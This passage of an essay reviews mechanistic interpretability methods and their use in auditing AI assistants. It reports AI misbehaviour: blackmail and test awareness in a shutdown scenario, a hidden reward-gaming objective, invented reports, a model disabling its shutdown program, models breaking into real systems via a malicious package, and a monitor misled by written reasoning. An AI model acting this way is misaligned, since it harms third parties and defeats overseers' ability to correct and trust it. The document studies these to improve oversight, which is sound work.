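Templeton and colleagues say that their set of features is incomplete and that they lacked a rigorous way to tell whether it captures what the model computes. The dictionaries left up to 35 per cent of the variance in a single layer's activations unexplained. It was also easier to check that a concept is present when a feature fires than to check that the feature fires whenever the concept is present. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm, because it may miss some cases.

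The missing features are probably mostly for rare concepts, because the rarer a concept was in the text, the larger the dictionary had to be before the concept got its own feature. A limited dictionary is therefore likely to miss rare forms of misbehaviour. The researchers did find features for deception, flattery and dangerous weapons, but cautioned that a model with a feature for deception doesn't necessarily deceive.

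### Tracing a circuit on one prompt

A list of features is like a list of a program's variables. Researchers also need to know how the model calculates one feature from another. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced a three-stage method for finding this out, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first build a replacement model, in which transcoders substitute for the MLP layers. Anthropic's version uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. This prevents the same feature from appearing repeatedly in successive layers.

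Next, they draw an attribution graph for one prompt, with the attention patterns and the normalization held fixed. They also add correction terms for whatever the transcoder got wrong. One feature's direct influence on another is then a simple product:

influence = activation of the first feature × weight from the first to the second

For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the next feature's input. Software removes the features and connections that hardly affect the answer, and a researcher groups the rest by meaning.

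Finally, the researchers test the graph by changing features in the original model. This test is essential because the replacement model could reach the same answer as the original through different steps.

In their best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, the features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that make the model name a capital. Together, the two groups activated features for the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, since a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced California's capital.

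Such clear results were the exception. Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, a graph covers only part of what the model does with the prompt, and the published examples are the successes.

The correction terms are one reason for the failures. They make the numbers add up, but nobody can interpret them, so a path that reaches one can't be traced any further. Fixed attention patterns are another reason, as in the "Aunt Sally" prompt. The method also has trouble explaining why something didn't happen, since the graph contains only features that were active. Each graph describes only one prompt, so researchers who want a general rule have to compare many graphs or examine the weights between features, where overlapping directions create many connections that have no real function.

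### The method in 2026 and the plan of 2021

Kamath and colleagues have since addressed the gap in attention. Researchers outside Anthropic have used attribution graphs to study planning in language models, and to study models that process images as well as text.

In the toy model, features were separate directions spread out as evenly as possible, like the corners of the pentagon. Bricken and colleagues concluded from the 2023 dictionaries that this picture was incomplete. Related features clump together, probably because they affect the output in similar ways. Some may be continuous families, which they call feature manifolds, rather than single directions. A dictionary would cut such a family into many separate features, which might explain why features keep splitting as dictionaries grow. If so, a larger dictionary would give a finer description but never a complete list.

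Sparse autoencoders also have competitors now. Bushnaq and colleagues divide up a model's weights instead of its activations, which brings the description closer to the mechanism. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, explain activations in words. A sentence is easier to read than a list of 300 features, but a fluent explanation can be wrong. Researchers at Google DeepMind have reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Some people still study individual neurons in language models, and no method has become the settled replacement for that approach.

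Outside replications support the basic finding that dictionaries contain many features people can understand. They include Nanda's experiment, OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4, and Gorton's work on InceptionV1. These results don't show whether the features are the units that the models use. Different laboratories could find similar features partly because they use methods that reward sparse descriptions.

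Researchers still use much of the 2021 method, including dividing the model into paths, holding attention patterns fixed, and analyzing the QK and OV circuits separately. They also still study units before connections, as Olah did in 2020. Sparse autoencoders do roughly what his group had hoped to do with polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

The largest change is that researchers now study an approximation of the model instead of its own weights. In 2021, they could rewrite a small attention-only model almost exactly as equations and compute tables directly from its weights, without any text. The features of a large model come from a second network that approximates the first, and they depend on the text researchers used to train that second network. Anthropic's site stated the aim of turning transformers into programs that people can understand. An attribution graph is closer to a partial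 record of one run of such a program, and a different prompt may take the model through steps that the record doesn't contain.

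## Has interpretability helped to check trained assistants?

Anthropic now examines the internals of its assistants before releasing them, combining the two programmes of 2021. The most useful finding so far is that Claude sometimes recognizes that a test is artificial without saying so, and that this recognition accounts for part of its good behaviour in one blackmail scenario. Both facts are hard to establish from a model's replies alone.

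The tools have been less useful for alerting researchers to problems. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that four of its models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. When researchers later examined the activations of two of the models, they found only weak evidence about what the models had believed.

### A model with a planted objective

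In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested whether auditors could discover a fault that a model was hiding. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who later studied the same model, describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Training had taught the model that the preference models in RLHF have a fixed set of biases, such as favouring replies that recommend bottled water or recipes that contain chocolate. It had also learned to cater to these biases and to hide this from users. The fault was close to the one Olah had worried about in 2021, a model that learns to score well instead of helping.

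Several teams then investigated the model. A team with black-box access could only send it text and read the replies, while white-box access also let a team study the model's internals. Amodei writes that multiple teams found the fault and that some of them used interpretability tools productively. He doesn't compare these tools with simpler methods, such as questioning the model or searching its training data, so his account is evidence that interpretability can help an auditor, but not that an auditor needs it.

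Because the researchers had planted the fault, they could tell whether an audit had failed, which is rarely possible with a commercial model. But a planted fault may leave clearer traces than one that develops unnoticed in ordinary training.

### Internal evidence in the system cards

With each new Claude model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and behaviour in tests. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, includes a section on the model's internals. The tests had become hard to trust because the model often wrote that a scenario looked like a test. Apollo Research, an outside organization that tested the model, found low rates of deception but couldn't rule out that the model's awareness of the tests was part of the reason (Fortune, 2025).

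Anthropic's researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations at different stages of training. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger. The same features were active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. The researchers used steering to suppress these features, both in honeypots and in longer auditing conversations. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

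Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of scenarios, in which a model might commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In the passage of the card that Willison quotes, the company explains that the model often said it recognized the tests, and that it probably also recognized them when it didn't say so. This changed what Anthropic was willing to conclude, but the decision rested mainly on the model's statements, from which Anthropic inferred that it also recognized tests without saying so.

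Internal evidence can also change how researchers interpret a single reply. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5 described in its model card, an automated auditor gave the model fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Opus 4.5 left the allegations out of its answer and instead reported invented progress in interpretability. The text alone could suggest that it was covering up bad news about its developer. Gurnee and colleagues later examined the model's activations on the search results and found representations of "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate it), which explains why it omitted the allegations but doesn't excuse the progress it invented.

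In early 2026, Anthropic experimented with three kinds of tools for investigating the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6: attribution graphs, features from sparse autoencoders, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. By the summer, Anthropic was including findings about models' internals in the summaries of its system cards. It reports in the summary for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes acts recklessly to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicate it is aware of transgressing when it does. Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, according to the summary of that model's card.

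These findings added caveats to the safety judgements but did not decide them. Anthropic considers Sonnet 5's awareness of tests a trend to follow closely, but says it has had only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its overall verdict largely on a comparison with the more capable Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose a very low alignment risk. Anthropic found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. The card is dated 24 July 2026, the same day Anthropic's reviewers identified the first three break-ins.

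### Reading the words a model could say

Gurnee and colleagues published their paper that month, introducing the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. This method translates an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the final one. This works badly in early layers because the model represents information differently there than in the final layer.

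The J-lens corrects for the difference. The researchers calculate how a small change in the stream h_ℓ at layer ℓ would alter the final stream, at the same token and at every later one. They average these effects over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

scores = W_U × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

J_ℓ is a matrix, W_U is the unembedding, and norm is the model's usual normalization. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging is important because an activation might lead to a word on a single prompt for reasons peculiar to that text. The average picks out activations that tend to produce the word across many contexts.

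As a toy example with invented numbers and no normalization, suppose the stream has two entries, which are (2, 1) at a middle layer. The unembedding uses the first entry as the score for "real" and the second as the score for "fake", so the logit lens ranks "real" higher. But if the later layers usually swap the two entries, J_ℓ h_ℓ is (1, 2), and the J-lens gives "fake" a probability of about 73 per cent.

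Each word has its own direction in the stream. Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the activations that can be produced by combining a few of these directions. They compare it to the "global workspace" described by an influential theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain has many specialized processes that work separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the comparison by contrasting posture and breathing, which the brain controls without our noticing, with a mental image, which we can describe.

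The paper's main claim is that the J-space has similar functions. The model can report what is in the J-space, change it on instruction and use it in reasoning. When the J-space is suppressed, the model still writes fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning that it doesn't write out. MLP layers amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, but they don't do this for directions that single neurons write to.

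Some attention heads also specialize in passing these contents from one token to later ones. In one experiment, the researchers inserted a concept into the activations and tested whether the model would report it. The model did so 54 per cent of the time, but only 9 per cent after they switched off the top 1 per cent of these heads. Switching off the same heads changed the model's most likely next token at 5 per cent of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2 per cent for random heads. The heads therefore mattered much more for reporting a concept than for ordinary prediction. The researchers take no position on whether the model has subjective experiences.

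### What the J-lens revealed about Claude

If a model's silent reasoning goes through words it could say, an auditor may be able to read a plan before the model acts on it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Sonnet 4.5 with a well-known scenario in which the model is an assistant with access to a company's email. It reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down the same day. Before the model had written anything, the J-lens list included "leverage" and "scandal" as it read about the affair, and "survival" and "shutdown" as it read about the planned shutdown.

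"Fake" and "fictional" appeared as well. To find out whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for about 30 such words from its middle layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the ablation:

| | Normal model | After the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| The model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

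This is the clearest case in which developers used a tool for reading the model to learn something its behaviour had not shown. A conventional test would have recorded no blackmail in 180 attempts. The model's awareness of the test was only one reason, since it still usually refused on ethical grounds after the ablation. The 7 per cent isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would attempt blackmail in a real company, because the scenario is extreme and an ablation can disturb other computations too.

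The researchers also returned to the model with the planted objective. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-ranked words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens didn't reveal them. Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to look for, but an auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among ordinary entries such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

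Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to examine a model whose misbehavior RLHF had only partly fixed. MacDiarmid and colleagues had first trained the model on invented documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks. Reinforcement learning on such tasks then taught it to cheat often, and it became misaligned in broader ways. After a round of RLHF for safety, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked on code as an agent. Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding requests to versions of the model from each stage and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" among the J-lens's top ten words. The count was near zero for an ordinary comparison model and high for the cheating model. RLHF reduced the count but did not eliminate it, so the J-lens still detected a trace of the problem.

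The count has two weaknesses as a check. On requests that didn't involve code, the J-lens showed nothing at any stage, so an auditor who used only general conversation would have missed the problem. The words were also common in the version that had read the documents but hadn't yet practised cheating, so they may partly reflect that a model has read a lot about deception rather than that it is about to deceive.

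The J-lens can also show how training has changed a healthy assistant. In one prompt, a user mentions having taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says that the pain is gone. While the finished assistant is still reading this sentence, "unsafe" and "dangerous" rank near the top of the lens's word list. Before the model was trained to be an assistant, words such as "pain" and "now" ranked there instead. Training thus changed how the model reads a user's message as well as how it answers.

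Sometimes the assistant's reaction doesn't appear in its written reply. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply, choosing the option it had rejected. The model went on to argue for that option in 88 per cent of cases, yet "BUT", in capitals, ranked high just after the rejected option.

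Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through the J-space. A model can carry out well-practised computations outside it, and these might include well-practised misbehaviour. The basic J-lens also covers only single-token concepts, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

The paper ends with a training method based on the same idea. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect on its principles and trained it only on suitable reflections. It then behaved better on uninterrupted tasks. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" had entered the J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement. The researchers had used interpretability to devise the training, which goes beyond checking the assistant. But developers who train a model in ways that change what the J-lens shows also need other evidence that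 its behaviour has improved.

### The break-ins of 2026

All four break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a practice system to retrieve secret information. Irregular, an outside company, had built the exercises. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic said in its first report, in July 2026, that the models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters that guard the released versions against misuse.

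In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used these to enter a security company's live database.

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet around it was a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, it withdrew that judgement and conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs from its statements alone. Anthropic's founders had wanted interpretability to help answer questions like whether a model believes what it says.

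The researchers used two tools on the activations. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe an activation in a paragraph of ordinary language. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. The table compares their results with those of two simpler experiments on Mythos 5:

| Method | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
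| Reading what the model wrote about evidence it received | it clearly treated 1% as a sign of the real internet | 79% when separate copies saw each item alone |
| Asking whether its actions might do real harm | 13% of answers admitted it | 27% when the question was a "private note" |
| T-lens, for words of doubt such as "perhaps" | slightly raised at 11.6% of positions where it called the environment simulated | 8.2% in matched text |
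| NLAs, for signs that the environment is real | present in 44 of the 234 actions where it called the environment simulated (19%) | – |

The difference in the first row is by far the largest, and measuring it required no access to activations. Another experiment without such access was just as informative. The researchers returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it was on the public internet stopped it in every run from uploading the package by its original route.

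The internal evidence supports the same conclusion but is much weaker. The T-lens difference is small. The 19 per cent figure is hard to judge without knowing how often NLAs describe a simulated system as real, and their descriptions sometimes include made-up details. They also described some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may be an accurate description of the text, because the answers were arguments that the model could continue.

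The researchers had a better comparison for an unreleased research model that had attacked a neighbouring system. When asked what it would do if its target were certainly real, the model usually said it would stop, but then found a reason to carry on. The NLAs repeatedly indicated rationalization in 10 of 210 such answers, and gave no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This difference makes the signal more credible, but the signal was absent from 95 per cent of the answers where one might expect it.

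Anthropic calls its interpretability results on Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. Its researchers trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because they have more experience interpreting them. But written reasoning had misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a program that looks for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when its input included the model's claims about a simulation, and about half when the researchers hid the reasoning and left only the actions and their results.

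Anthropic's pre-release audits had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. Interpretability doesn't remove this limitation, because researchers can only examine what a model computes in the situations they give it. The Mythos 5 card had described milder recklessness, along with evidence from the model's internals that it knew it was transgressing. That evidence turned out to be relevant, but the card didn't lead Anthropic to expect an attack on a real company.

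Anthropic also looked for causes in the model's training and found no single one. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one without certain exercises that teach a model to accept failure and respect limits. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. The released model averages about 4.1 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best and 10 is worst, while a version with more such exercises averages about 2.8. Anthropic chose this remedy by observing the model's behaviour rather than by examining its internal workings.

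### What outsiders have confirmed

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the blackmail ablation on Sonnet 4.5 or check how often the NLAs were wrong about Mythos 5. They can test the methods on other models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small J-lens example on an open model, and Neuronpedia offers J-lens results for several. Such work can confirm that the J-lens produces sensible lists of words, but not what Anthropic found in Claude.

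Anthropic also invited experts to comment on the workspace paper (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Two of them, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, had helped develop the theory behind the paper. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), is based on several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, one of the paper's authors. The paper was still changing at the time, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is serious criticism, but it isn't a replication of the paper's results.

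The most substantial outside check on the safety judgements comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, with access to the unredacted version and other materials. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

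METR wrote this in March 2026. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system that January, but nobody noticed until August. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, Anthropic found the missed records while collecting material for METR. The discovery doesn't refute METR's reasoning, because the public wasn't using that early version, but it does show that the absence of known incidents can depend on how thoroughly someone has looked for them.

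METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to Anthropic's staff and to records from outside the period of the break-ins. Until METR reports its findings, Anthropic is the only source for what the models' activations revealed.

### The goal for 2027

In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer term, he wanted a scan of a model to have a high probability of finding many kinds of fault, including lying, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users bypass its safeguards. He would "bet strongly" on such a scan being reliable even for very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

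Interpretability has progressed since spring 2025, when the main evidence that its tools could find a fault was one exercise with a planted objective. By autumn 2026, researchers had found signs of two kinds of implanted misalignment using ordinary prompts, and Anthropic was examining the internals of each major model before release.

The tools are still a long way from "reliably" detecting "most" problems. Estimating the share they detect would require testing them on many models with known faults, without telling the testers what the faults are, and counting the misses and false alarms. The two implanted cases are too few for such an estimate, and the researchers knew the answer in both. In the real cases of 2026, people found the break-ins by searching records of what the models had done. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one incident, so Anthropic widened the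 search to 481 million.

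## Is reverse engineering a sound route to safety?

Anthropic discovered the break-ins by searching records, which fits critics' complaint since 2023 that simpler methods often work better. The critics are right, at least, that complete reverse engineering of a large model is too uncertain to rely on for safety. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who defends the goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), concedes that it may be impossible. Partial understanding has a better record, especially for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

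Other companies have drawn different conclusions from this. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Nanda had worked on Anthropic's first circuits paper. By December, the team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main aim. Gao still wants to pursue complete reverse engineering, starting with small models.

### Is a large network too complex to explain?

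In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare a large network to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking individual molecules. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, to a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, about a billionth of the size. They argue that if such an explanation existed, the model itself could probably be far simpler.

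Any short explanation has to leave something out, and they expect that to be the unusual cases. Much of a model's complexity may exist to handle those cases, and the risks are often there.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that disappointed. Some saliency maps hardly changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. One neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to respond to a clear type of sentence until researchers tried another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did a single task, and the components they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

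Only some of this evidence counts against circuits research. Saliency maps aren't meant to recover a mechanism, and the BERT neuron is a reason to study features instead of neurons. The Chinchilla study is the best example of evidence that does count against it, because the researchers studied a mechanism in a large model and explained only part of it.

Defenders can reply that nobody needs to keep the whole explanation in mind, just as a programmer can answer a question about a large program by reading the relevant part. But a commenter on Gao's essay points out that to be certain of the answer, a researcher must also show that nothing elsewhere in the model overrides that part, and so has to deal with all the detail after all. Experiments can also mislead because networks "self-repair", meaning that other components compensate when researchers remove one. Complexity is therefore a strong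 reason to doubt that reverse engineering can provide guarantees, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it can give useful answers to particular questions.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team suggests that networks have some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. The team thinks interpretability has succeeded with the clear structure and made little progress on the rest. Research on induction heads is consistent with this view, since simple matching rules missed about a quarter of one head's contribution even in a two-layer model.

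Researchers in the field have documented many of its problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a review with more than 20 authors, including researchers at Anthropic and DeepMind. Nanda's team refers readers to it for a longer list of flaws in sparse autoencoders. One flaw is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a more general feature should cover. The general feature then misses those cases, so it would make an unreliable alarm.

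Olah himself hoped that researchers would find structures bigger than circuits in large models. Hendrycks and Hiscott want to start at that higher level. They recommend representation engineering, which finds a pattern across many neurons that accompanies a trait such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses that pattern. Hendrycks helped develop this method, so he is also arguing for his own approach.

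### Do simpler methods work better?

Nanda once listed 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risks from AI. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie disagreed with most of them in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He argued that other methods would probably achieve the same goals better, especially when the problem is deception. Nanda's team also credits Stephen Casper of MIT, among others, with arguing for a more practical approach before it did.

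Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied to Segerie that this is the wrong way to judge new science, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. That is true of some breakthroughs, but it doesn't help tell a promising programme from a failing one. Segerie later became more optimistic about what interpretability could achieve, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and representation engineering, but he stood by his view of the community's priorities.

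DeepMind's researchers tested sparse autoencoders directly. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in March 2025 on an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which are about the simplest tool that uses a model's activations. To train a probe, researchers collect activations from harmful and harmless prompts and learn one weight for each entry of the activation vector x:

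P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

With invented numbers, an activation of (2, 1), weights of (1.5, −0.5) and a bias of −1 give a total of 1.5, which converts to a probability of about 82 per cent. The calculation doesn't require anyone to know what the individual entries mean.

The alternative was a sparse probe, which makes the same kind of calculation from a few features of a sparse autoencoder. The researchers expected it to do better on unfamiliar prompts because a few meaningful features should capture the harmful intent, while a probe that uses every entry might learn accidental differences between the two sets of examples.

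They used a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's open model, and 4,046 training prompts. Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text designed to get past a model's safety training. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent requests that the probes hadn't seen, such as a request for synonyms of the key words.

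The researchers evaluated the probes by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| One autoencoder feature | much worse, even on the training prompts | below the linear probe |
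| About 20 autoencoder features | nearly perfect | clearly below the linear probe |

The sparse probes were therefore weakest where Smith and colleagues had expected them to be strongest. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder's copy of the activations was also missing some of the relevant information. On the new prompts, a linear probe trained on that copy scored 0.048 lower with the original autoencoder and 0.039 lower with the one trained further. The loss on familiar prompts was less than 0.003.

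The comparison slightly understates the value of sparse autoencoders, because the researchers had used them to clean the data for both kinds of probe. One of the best features for separating the harmful set from the harmless set detected question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while the harmful set contained only instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation.

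Other groups got similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on many datasets and found simple methods could match autoencoders, even at discovering accidental patterns in data. Apollo Research got better results from linear probes than from autoencoders when it tried to detect deception. Anthropic researchers studying prompts about misusing biology found a slight advantage for autoencoders, though Smith and colleagues suspect a better kind of probe would remove it.

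Smith and colleagues found their own result disheartening, but not reason enough to change direction. Because of the parallel failures, they gave basic research on sparse autoencoders less priority. They kept the method as one of their tools, but no longer expected it to transform the field, which they suspected had invested too much in it.

The test supports Segerie when developers already know what they are looking for. A linear probe needs labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a fault they haven't thought of. Nanda's team still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovery. In one project the team supervised, researchers studying false answers came across features that showed whether a model recognized a person or thing. Changing these features could make the model invent facts or say that it didn't know.

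### Can researchers rule out deception?

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a scan that finds most faults, including lying. Writing in a personal capacity, Nanda (2025) doubted in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current research could produce a highly reliable check on systems far more capable than people. He had the same doubts about every other method.

His main reason is that it is hard to prove a negative. A circuit for deception would be evidence that the model deceives, but researchers who find none may have missed it. This is a serious problem for sparse autoencoders, since the features missing from a dictionary are probably mostly for rare concepts, and a model might plan deception only rarely.

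A more extreme version of the argument is that a model could hide its plans as thoroughly as encryption hides a message. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that this is possible in principle, but argues that training produces special kinds of algorithm, which are unlikely to be so well hidden. This reasonably answers the claim that detection is impossible, but it doesn't show that today's tools would detect anything, and it may not apply to a capable model that tries to avoid detection.

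Nanda concludes that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several. The value of a second check depends heavily on whether it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that behavioural tests miss 40 per cent of deceptive models and an internal check misses 30 per cent. If the two fail independently, only 12 per cent of deceptive models pass both. If every model that the internal check misses also passes the behavioural tests, 30 per cent pass both, the same as with the internal check alone.

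Interpretability has an advantage for safety because it doesn't depend on the model's self-reports. Linear probes don't depend on them either, so this advantage supports examining a model's internals but doesn't show that reverse-engineering the whole model is necessary.

The planted-fault exercise is weaker evidence than it might seem. Nanda's team admires it, but points out that the auditors had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents. Some of the auditors' solutions amounted to an elaborate search for those documents, which the team doubts would work on a real case.

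### Could interpretability speed up AI development?

If researchers understand how a model works, they may also learn how to build a better one. The clearest examples come from research on induction heads. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues studied state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of attending to every earlier token. On small tasks inspired by the induction-head research, existing state-space models had trouble recalling earlier tokens and comparing tokens with one another, so the team designed a new layer, H3, to do both. Gu and Dao also tested Mamba, a later state-space model, on an induction task.

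Circuits research influenced new architectures in these cases, but it may not have sped up AI progress, since the designers had other ideas and might have found the same weaknesses without it.

Reasoning models provide another example. In a project that Nanda's team supervised, researchers compared a model trained to reason with the base model it came from. The largest differences were at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model checks its work. When the researchers steered the base model to do this at the right moments, it recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They still needed the reasoning model to choose those moments, so the steered base model couldn't replace it.

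Complete success at reverse engineering could have a larger effect. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that a short explanation would allow a much simpler model, finding one would make AI cheaper. So far, though, interpretability has more often made models less efficient. For example, OpenAI's sparse transformers take far more compute to train and run than ordinary ones. Side effects are a reason to consider each publication carefully, but those known so far are too small to be a strong argument against the whole field.

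### DeepMind's pragmatic programme

In December 2025, Nanda's team described the approach it had adopted instead. The team starts from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests. It then chooses a "proxy task", something researchers can measure on a current model to show progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first, including changing the prompt and reading the reasoning that a model writes out. It uses or invents more complicated methods only if these fail.

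The team tested this approach on a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

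They never had to look inside the model, which is a good argument for trying easy methods first. But the explanation doesn't cover every model. Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

Nanda's team took its main example from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recognized many safety tests as tests. A steering vector derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts suppressed this recognition most effectively. Despite years of work on sparse autoencoders, their features did not beat it. The team had expected autoencoders to make this kind of steering easier.

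The example gives less support to another recommendation from Nanda's team, which is to set a time limit for open-ended exploration, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a proxy task. Jack Lindsey, who led the Anthropic work, told the team that proxy tasks help him mainly at the end of a project. His study began with curiosity about what would happen if Claude believed it was in real use. Several steering vectors stopped Claude from mentioning tests but did not lead it to attempt blackmail, so his team had to keep experimenting to understand the difference. Nanda's team accepts that Lindsey works well this way, but thinks that his judgement and early access to new models make him a poor guide for most researchers.

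Ngo objected to the programme on the same grounds that he had objected to Segerie's essay. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting the uses of their theories before inventing them. Others replied that most progress comes from smaller steps. Another commenter, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the community's admiration for Olah.

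*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* contrasts targeted tools with complete understanding of a model, which might one day guarantee that the model reports its beliefs honestly. Its author doubts that targeted tools could change the situation as much, and asks whether they only make existing safety methods somewhat better. Nanda's team would probably accept that description, since it expects to reduce the risk without removing it.

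### The case for persisting

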